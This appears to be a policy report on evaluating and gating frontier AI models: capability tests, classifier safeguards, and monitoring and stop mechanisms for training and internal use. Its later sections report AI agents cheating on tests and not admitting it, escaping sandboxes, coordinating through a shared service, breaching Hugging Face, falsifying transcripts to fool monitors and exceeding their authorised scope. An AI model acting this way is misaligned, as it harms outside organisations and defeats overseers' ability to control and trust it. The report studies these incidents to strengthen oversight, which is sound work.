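The British government gave a more alarming account in December 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. Hong's study shows why such claims need a control group. More than half of its participants without AI models succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected novices to find difficult.

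Since developers can't run an eight-week trial before every release, they could run one every year or so, record where novices fail, and test each new model on those points. If a new model correctly gives the sequences and materials that the 2025 models got wrong, the developer should stop relying on the old trial.

### Scores that are too high or too low

Some of AISI's tests are now saturated, like the ones OpenAI retired. Only six of its narrower hacking tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time on a deliberately small budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps this limit so that it can compare models over time. Without it, success rates would be too high to estimate how long a task the best models can handle.

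Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar problem. Astra scored 100% on two groups of single tasks but only 52% on evasion (avoiding detection), compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evasion test could still be used for a gate that depended on hiding from defenders, but a gate about finding flaws would need a harder test. Zero Energy took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Developers and institutes therefore need to start on the next test before models have beaten the current one.

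Scores can also be too low if a model recognises that it is being tested and holds back. In April 2026 AISI put an agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment and tried to hide who was running it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. This doesn't show that the agent would deliberately fail a test, but a model that did could appear harmless enough for a developer to open a tier. Testers can look for this by disguising some tasks as ordinary work and comparing the scores with those on undisguised tasks. They can also briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks. If its scores rise sharply, the model may have had the ability all along.

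Cheating inflates test scores. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, for example by exploiting the test environment instead of doing the task. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models did not reliably report the cheating when AISI asked about it, so testers have to read the logs before they count a success. They should still keep the cheating runs, because a model that breaks the limits of a test has shown a different dangerous ability. Some agents have gone on to reach real systems outside the test.

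### Who tests, and with what access

A developer can test its model earlier and more thoroughly than anyone else because it has the weights, the training data and every intermediate checkpoint. It also loses money if the model fails its tests. Outside testers have less to lose from an unwelcome result, but the developer decides which version they get and when.

Government institutes have tested models before release since at least 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST's (2024) o1 report included a section on presenting uncertainty. For Zero Energy, AISI got models with their cyber safeguards disabled. An outside tester working through the public safeguards would mostly be testing those safeguards, and the results could not support an argument that the model lacks a capability.

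AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that good tests are becoming longer and more expensive while faster release cycles leave less time for them. At GPT-6 Astra's median pace, 12 runs of the Zero Energy range would take three weeks if done one after another. Testers with enough computing power can do all the runs at once and finish in about two days, but people still have to build the range and check the logs.

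UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before AISI published its Zero Energy results. GPT-6 Astra had been out for about three months. OpenAI may have known the results earlier, but the public could not use them to judge either model when the models were released.

Independent evaluators also have to pay for computing. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of a university-scale leaderboard that spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks. An evaluator that accepts free usage from the developer can run more tests but becomes more dependent on that developer. A contract signed before testing begins could set the amount of computing and protect the evaluator's right to publish. The developer should also disclose how many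 days the testers had, which checkpoint they used and which safeguards were off.

### Evidence for each tier

The table below draws together this evidence but is not an existing standard, and its 1% limit is only an example. A developer should set its own limit before testing, based on its threat model. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes the checkpoint, adds powerful tools or greatly raises usage limits.

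| Access that would open | Version to test | Evidence to require | Who should test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, because the model lacks the ability | Final checkpoint, with refusals removed | An upper bound below the limit, such as 1% per run, on several tests that models have not saturated. In biology, a trial that rules out the uplift in the threshold, plus new tests of the steps where novices failed | Developer and an outside body that is free to publish |
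| Everyone, with safeguards blocking the ability | Final checkpoint, with refusals removed | Success rates at small and large budgets, to identify which tasks the safeguards must stop; separate tests of the safeguards | Developer and an outside body |
| Vetted users, with fewer refusals | The exact version those users will get | How much more it can do than the public version, since an attacker would gain this from a stolen account | Developer, with an outside body checking a sample of logs |
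| A small top tier, with a permissive version | The permissive version, with expert users and specialist tools | The worst harm one account could do, including results on real products whose owners consent. The developer uses this to set the number of users and the monitoring | Developer and a government institute |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | A copy that testers have retrained to remove refusals and improve dangerous skills | The same upper bound as in the first row, with a larger margin, because the developer can't withdraw the model | Developer and at least two outside bodies |

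## Testing the safeguards before general release

A model that can help with a dangerous task may still be approved for general release if its safeguards reliably stop people from using that ability. For example, Anthropic judged that the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon (*System Card*, 2026). The company still released Fable 5.1 to everyone in September, with the biology safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Before such a release, the developer has to show that the model is safe when combined with everything that limits its use.

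If the safeguards fail, little else keeps the public from using the dangerous ability. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that Anthropic had considered Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the safeguards, too great a cyber risk to release publicly.

Capability tests can't show whether safeguards will withstand attempts to bypass them. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with hacking than the older Opus 4.8, because the classifiers flagged requests throughout the hacking tests and passed them to Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that the classifiers recognise ordinary hacking requests. But benchmarks don't include the attempts to evade the classifiers that an attacker will make, so the safeguards need a separate test.

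### What each layer catches

Developers combine several safeguards because each one is imperfect. Anthropic calls this "defense in depth", according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

Trained refusals cover the widest range of subjects, including harms for which the developer has built no classifier. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's refusals on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with the additional safeguards off. The model avoided giving harmful help 94.67% of the time through the API and 99.53% of the time on Anthropic's own website, where standing instructions tell the model how to handle such requests. Anthropic graded strictly, counting as failures some answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail. Its reviewers also found that the model did not always hold to a safety judgement through a long conversation.

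A classifier can block an answer even after a user has gotten the model to give it, and the developer can retrain the classifier without retraining the model. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier has two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a second language model. That model's verdict and the probe's together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

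The probe has to flag requests broadly because the second stage can correct most of its false alarms but never receives the harmful requests the probe misses. Suppose the probe passes 98% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones to the second stage, which blocks 97% of the harmful requests it receives and 10% of the harmless ones. Together they block about 95% of all harmful requests and 1% of all harmless ones.

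Monitoring across sessions can detect patterns that no single conversation reveals, such as a sudden change in an account's requests. But by the time a pattern is clear, the attacker may already have some of what they wanted.

Suspending accounts limits how many harmful requests a person can make. If each harmful request has an independent 95% chance of being caught, someone who makes 100 has a 99% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer suspends the account after the third block, that chance falls to 14%. But an honest user whose harmless requests are blocked 1% of the time can also expect three blocks in every 300 requests, so the developer needs more evidence than a count of blocks before suspending an account.

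Testers have to attack the complete system of safeguards, because a developer can't work out its strength by multiplying the error rates of its layers. If two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests, together they miss 0.25% if their failures are unrelated, but 5% if they fail on the same requests. Attackers look for requests that both layers miss.

### Four measures

A release gate for a protected system needs at least four figures:

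- the miss rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the system answers
- the false-block rate, which is the share of harmless requests that it stops
- the effort needed to defeat it, in hours, money and skill
- the time the developer takes to detect a failure and repair it

With any given classifier, the developer has to choose between missing more attacks and blocking more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier blocks as a precaution. Widening the margin catches more disguised attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests from students and doctors. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error.

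Testers should measure what an attacker gains from a jailbreak (a technique for getting past safeguards) as well as the effort it takes. Anthropic rates jailbreaks on four scales: how much capability they add beyond the attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much human work it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. A technique that took an expert two weeks and works for one task is a much smaller problem than one that anyone can copy from a forum and use for any task.

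Repairing a failure quickly matters less if the developer takes a long time to notice it. If attackers use a technique for 30 days before the developer detects it, and the repair takes three more days, about 90% of the exposure comes before the repair begins.

### One million requests

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a safeguard blocks can be harmless. Suppose a system detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. If it receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, it will block 950 harmful requests and miss 50. It will also block 9,990 harmless requests, so fewer than 9% of its 10,940 blocks will be correct.

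The classifier still gives investigators a useful start, because about one in 12 of the requests it blocks is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 across all traffic. But a developer that treated every block as proof of bad intent would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

Vetting users removes many of the harmful requests, so each block in a restricted tier is even less likely to be correct. The table compares the public with a restricted tier that sends the same number of requests, assuming that vetting has removed 90% of the harmful ones. The last column also assumes that the vetted users are security testers, whose legitimate work resembles an attack and triggers the classifier 20% of the time. All the figures are invented.

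| Per million requests | Public | Vetted users with ordinary work | Vetted security testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful requests stopped | 950 | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 9,999 | 199,980 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 8.7% | 0.9% | 0.05% |

Switching the classifier off for the public would unblock about 11 harmless requests for every additional harmful one. Switching it off for the security testers would unblock about 2,100. This difference is the reason for relaxing safeguards for vetted users, but the comparison weights all harmful requests equally. An attacker who steals a vetted account probably has a more serious plan than the average member of the public who makes a harmful request.

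A developer that relaxes the classifiers also relies more on the model's own refusals. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. A developer that relaxes the classifiers for such a model should therefore monitor the accounts more closely.

Vetting users can also make blocks in the public tier more accurate, without any change to the classifier. If half of the 9,990 false blocks affected professionals who then moved to a restricted tier, the share of public-tier blocks that are correct would rise from 9% to 16%.

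### What testers found in Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top score on Anthropic's own test of cyber coverage, which was too easy for them. The company also ran an automated attacker that tried to complete tasks such as a ransomware attack in an isolated environment. The attacker could make up to 400 calls per session and was told when the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

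Anthropic also gave three outside organisations the chance to attack the safeguards.

| Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and no universal jailbreak; in four sessions, an exploit with help from a second, weaker model |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that could be weaponised |
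| Gray Swan | An automated attacker, on 24 scenarios with known flaws and 200 questions | No working exploits; useful answers to two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones |

These results are encouraging but limited by the effort behind them. Seventy-four hours is about two working weeks for one person, while thousands of people can spend months trying to get past the safeguards after release. Gray Swan's result of none in 100 is still consistent with a success rate of up to 3% at 95% confidence, and that limit applies only to the same attacker and similar questions.

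The four sessions in which Trajectory Labs got an exploit are harder to interpret. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little. Testers could check this by giving a weaker model the same tasks and the same amount of human help, without Fable. If that model failed, Fable's contribution would count as uplift even though it never produced the whole attack. Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity, but described bypassing its safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

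Government testing has been uneven. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time. Help Net Security reports that AISI, Frontier Design and the non-profit evaluator METR tested the next version, which underlies both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, before release. But a test of the underlying model doesn't measure Fable's safeguards.

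### Fewer blocks, and what they cost

Anthropic accepted Fable 5's broad biology blocks because otherwise it would have had to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. By August it had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier, cutting biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Users could then ask about their lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. The company verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but that phrase does not give the miss rate.

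The drop of about 55% in blocks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 leaves a similar gap. TecAdmin says the drop was in blocks "on legitimate requests", but the figure Help Net Security reports counts every block, including correct ones.

In the million-request example, a 55% cut would leave 4,923 of the 10,940 blocks. If the classifier still caught 950 harmful requests, the false-block rate would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%, and 19% of blocks would be correct. The total would also be 4,923 if the classifier blocked 4,423 harmless requests and caught only 500 harmful ones, in which case misses would have risen tenfold. Correct blocks are such a small share of the total that it doesn't show how many harmful requests the classifier missed. Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are equally robust therefore needs separate evidence.

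OpenAI tightened GPT-6.2's cyber safeguards and accepted that they would block more harmless requests. That tradeoff is easier to justify for models that OpenAI rates as Critical. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, which covers models that still depend on people to complete large operations, but noted that the model was getting closer to the higher tier. To compare the two companies' choices, an outside tester would have to send the same harmful and harmless requests to both systems.

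Repairs can also increase false blocks. After the June report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers only the reported technique, not others that people may find later. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It also said that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Fable 5 was offline for two to three weeks, but a dispute with the government took up part of that time, so the outage is a poor measure of how quickly Anthropic can make a repair.

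### Customers whose data the developer doesn't keep

Some businesses use AI models under zero data retention, meaning the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers. A hospital whose staff put patient records into prompts has good reason to want this. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer can't learn what is normal for the account or link requests from different days. If the developer discovers a new jailbreak, it can't search old traffic to find out who has already used it.

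Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent misuse attempts involved stolen business logins, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that users had to accept 30 days of data retention when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June. This gives investigators a month of history, though a patient attacker can work over a longer period. In September the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it developed with more than 100 customers. Customers store the prompts and answers in cloud infrastructure they control, and automated monitoring runs there.

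This compromise is sensible when an honest customer's login is stolen, since the monitoring can detect the thief. It may work less well against a dishonest customer, who controls the storage, so the developer should have a way to confirm that the records are complete. The system was still in private beta in November, with customers including Salesforce and Stripe. Eligible customers who have not adopted it can use Fable 5.2 with neither retention nor the new monitoring. Anthropic released the model before its monitoring covered every customer, whereas a strict gate would have required these customers to wait or accept retention.

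### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had "recently paused" the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage.

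The pause is narrower than some headlines suggested. Amodei says it pushed back some model launches, but he did not announce the withdrawal of any model already on sale. He referred only to general release, so Anthropic could still offer a new model to vetted users. The pause does not cover development, and in the same essay Amodei calls a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Several reports confused the release pause with Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model. For example, Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* mostly describes the training delay, despite its title. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguishes the two. The training delay runs until January, when Anthropic will decide whether to extend it. The release pause has no set end date and will last until the classifiers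 improve. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safeguards, monitoring, security and alignment, and is moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November with safeguards it called robust, and three weeks later described its classifiers as below standard. Anthropic may have found the weakness after the release, since Amodei did not say in the quoted passage when the pause began. The two statements are also compatible if the standard rises with capability. The expected harm from misses is roughly the number of harmful requests, times the miss rate, times the harm that each answer makes possible. If a new model doubles the harm per answer, the miss rate has to halve to keep the expected harm the same.

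Some evidence suggests that capability is rising this quickly. Help Net Security reports that, according to a Mozilla engineer, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for flaws in Firefox. Finding flaws for Mozilla is different from using them to harm people, but the increase suggests that safeguards "as robust as" the previous version's may already provide less protection than before. On this reading, Anthropic considered the classifiers adequate for Fable 5.2 but not for the models that follow it.

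The pause also partly addresses a common doubt about safety tests. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that models need testing and outside audits, but worries that the tests have no "teeth", meaning that a bad result may not stop a release. Here, a bad result did delay some launches, at a cost to the company. However, Anthropic set the standard, ran the assessment and will decide when its classifiers have improved enough. Amodei also gave no miss rate or other figure in the passage that announced the pause. If Anthropic published its target now and let an outside body measure the classifiers against it, the public could tell a real improvement from a lowered standard when the next model goes on sale.

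## Gates on training and internal use

Anthropic's release pause keeps its next models from the public, but a model can do harm before any customer uses it. This mattered less when models only answered questions, but a model that can run code, use a network and work unsupervised for days can damage other people's systems during training or a test. A developer whose only gate is at public release has no gate that could prevent that damage.

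Developers run capability tests with safeguards off or reduced, so their staff may have access to a more dangerous version of a model than the public will ever get. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a dishonest employee could misuse such a version or an outside attacker could get hold of it. The model may also cause harm without anyone directing it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares this to a plane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who never boarded it.

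### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test measured whether models could write working attacks on flawed software, according to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and placed each agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents could still download software through an internal service they all shared. Some of their tasks were impossible by mistake.

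On 8 July, agents began using the shared service to leave each other messages, and some reached the internet through a flaw in the service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat on the test. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code in the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway.

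OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent in a training run using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in the same hacking test. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, the agents got out through a different flaw.

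OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The failure to act on the 27 June alert is the hardest to excuse, because responders knew that the agents were using the service as a message board and let the run continue. When developers set a gate, they need to write down beforehand a finding that will stop the work, so that nobody has to argue for stopping it.

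A gate at release would not have helped, because most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI says the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol, so a rule based on size alone would not have singled it out.

Other tests went wrong in similar ways. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anadolu Agency reported the details in July, and Reuters reported a fourth case in September. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, describes another escape at OpenAI that month.

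| Disclosed in 2026 | Model | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Unreleased OpenAI model | Got onto the internet and published benchmark results that OpenAI had told it to keep private | Transformer |
| 30 July | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model | Breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April; a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems | Anadolu Agency |
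| September | Anthropic model | A fourth hacking incident | Reuters |
| September | OpenAI research model in training | Got limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot | The Insider |

Developers should expect some models to leave their test environments and plan for it. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. That exact combination may well be rare, but two companies had several other cases within months.

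### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Protections that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Research: training and testing | A sandbox, with no live internet during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring |
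| Internal deployment: employees' practical work | Potentially the internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment: use by people and organisations outside | Whatever the product and the customer allow | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings |

Alignment here means that the model acts as its developers and users intend. System-level controls are limits the developer builds around the model, such as standing instructions and automatic review of its actions. OpenAI relies on isolation during training because it doesn't yet know how well aligned the model is. Once employees use the model for real work, it needs to reach real systems, so other protections have to replace isolation. The table's account of what a model can reach inside the company comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026),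 a Chinese summary of OpenAI's post.

OpenAI makes these decisions itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, makes recommendations, which senior management can reject under the 2025 framework. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions. OpenAI writes that its judgements at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear whether every model gets that review.

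#### Stopping a run

OpenAI now has its strongest models continuously attack its research environment, looking for a way to reach the internet or communicate with other agents. Because it assumes that isolation will sometimes fail, it also uses monitoring. A first layer checks the model's internal activity, and other models then examine anything suspicious. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If an alert suggests a serious breach and staff can't rule it out within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

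OpenAI announced the off switch, called Control Room, on 9 November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each research job gets an identification number, and the system that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to run. When staff or a monitor orders a stop, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests. Researchers change their own code often, so OpenAI put the switch in the shared system underneath it.

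OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If staff had used their full 30 minutes and Control Room its full 35 seconds, more than 29 hours would still have remained before the breach.

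The replay is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the same incident. Agents can also mislead monitors that read transcripts by falsifying the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, making it appear that they had run different commands. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity should be harder to fool this way.

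The September escape was a better test because nobody had chosen it in advance. On 20 September, a configuration error let a model in training reach the live internet. The isolation had failed again, two months after the first breach, but this time the monitoring worked. The monitor flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

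OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It acknowledged that meeting its stricter security standards had brought significant costs and delays to its frontier research. A developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to make exceptions, which is a good reason to write down the conditions for restarting before a pause begins.

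#### Withdrawing a model from staff

The unreleased model that published its own benchmark results had been in use inside OpenAI. It was designed to work alone for long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI withdrew staff access and investigated the cause of the model's behaviour. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to retain them. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it, and tested the monitor by replaying a small set of internal activity.

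When the monitor pauses a session, the employee can examine the work and let it continue. This keeps false alarms from wasting much time, but it gives the decision to someone who wants the task finished. A second person should have to approve a restart after any serious alert.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, gives OpenAI credit for withdrawing a model its staff liked and for publishing a candid account. He doubts that monitoring can be the long-term answer for models that keep trying to get around their restrictions, since the attempts will become harder to catch as the models improve. On his view, repeated patches are dangerous if the developer never fixes the underlying tendency. OpenAI's training for better memory addressed one cause, but a model that remembers a rule may still break it.

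OpenAI has better evidence for the controls in its products. In a test it built after the Hugging Face attack, running the models with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This supports relying on system-level controls at external deployment. It also means a model can be safe enough for customers but dangerous in a research environment where those controls are off, so developers need separate evidence for each stage.

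### A safety case in outline

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers already write them in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.) Six weeks later, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

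The table below shows how a developer could support a claim that its next training run will not harm anyone else's systems. The evidence is invented. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, will test claims at OpenAI similar to those in the second and third rows.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
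| Agents can't reach the internet or each other | Strong models try to escape for two weeks and fail | Any outside connection, or any message passed between sandboxes |
| Training doesn't reward getting around safeguards | Reviewers inspect highly rewarded attempts and remove impossible tasks | Cheating that earned a reward and stayed in the training data |
| Monitors would detect an escape | The monitors flag all 300 staged escapes within 30 minutes | A missed escape, or an agent that can alter the records the monitor reads |
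| Staff would stop the run in time | Staff pass unannounced drills at night and at weekends | A serious alert that stays unresolved for 30 minutes while the run continues |

If the monitors catch all 300 staged escapes, their true miss rate is probably at most about 1%, but only for escapes like the staged ones.

The column of defeating findings is the most important. If OpenAI had had a case like this one in May, the first exchange of notes between agents would have defeated its first supporting claim. The staff on call in June would not have needed to judge whether a message board was serious, because the case would already have required them to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages at the time.

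A safety case can still miss the danger entirely because its writers choose which claims to include. Before May, they might not have thought of a software download service as a way for agents to communicate. The developer should therefore pay a separate team to look for flaws in the argument, including its unstated assumptions.

Approval can also become a formality. In September OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation. If every research job now needs one, reviewers may approve hundreds of jobs by habit on the same weak argument. Mowshowitz similarly complains that a company could write risk reports to satisfy the rules without taking the exercise seriously. A developer could guard against this by publishing how often its reviewers reject a case and what they found wrong.

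### GPT-6.1 Astra and alignment tests

For a gate on alignment, testers need to know what a model does without being asked, especially when breaking a rule would help it finish a task.

The Next Web reported in September that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had requested the attack, and its targets were outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

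If each run were independent, ten runs would give a 97% chance of at least one such attack with Astra and a 48% chance with Sol. Both rates are too high for an agent with access to real systems and no other controls. The figures count only completed attacks, and Astra is much better at hacking, so it may have succeeded more often without making more attempts. Counting attempts as well would show whether Astra also has a stronger tendency to attack.

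OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, with its safeguards on, but held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed this in November, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The account of what went wrong comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report, relayed by Reuters on 28 September, that OpenAI had shelved a public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

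This is good evidence that an alignment test can stop a commercial release, but it gives little indication of where OpenAI sets the limit. GPT-6 Astra also went outside its task in AISI's simulation, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The public would need the test, the pass mark and all three models' results to tell whether OpenAI had fixed the fault in 6.2, contained it with safeguards, or changed its standard.

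Delaying a public release also doesn't stop employees from using the model. A model that tends to exceed its authority is at least as worrying inside the company, where it may have access to source code and internal systems, so a failed alignment test should block internal deployment too.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay

AI models now help build their successors. A flawed model could write faulty training code or hide an unwelcome result, which could damage the next model before anyone noticed.

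Anthropic announced a small gate against this on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Anthropic calls the wait experimental, and Amodei presents it as a first step towards limiting full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

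Two weeks is enough to run a prepared set of tests, but probably too short to investigate a strange result. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, spread over 18 days, studying roughly one week of activity. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months. The wait would be a stronger gate if Anthropic named the tests it must complete in that time and kept the model out of capability research until the model passed them. Because the wait starts after training ends, other controls have to prevent an escape during training.

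Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model comes before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Amodei's main reasons were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. Security work has to come first because anyone who steals the weights can use the model without any of the developer's later gates.

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's findings support him. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. At that rate, a six-week delay forgoes as much progress on such tasks as a 12-week delay would have a year ago. Safety staff still get only six weeks' work done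 in that time, however fast the models improve, unless AI speeds up their work too.

### When a company judges its own gates

OpenAI and Anthropic write these tests, interpret the results and decide when work may resume. Both lose money and time when a gate stops work. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control" at a company that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested those claims. But a company can misjudge its own work without bad motives, as happened when the staff on call let the June run continue.

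The usual proposal is for developers to let outsiders check, and the Hugging Face investigation shows what this can add. In its report, OpenAI explained the attack as an attempt to find the test's answers online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. A developer that accepted only OpenAI's explanation might hide the answers better but leave the agents with the same reason to attack the scorer.

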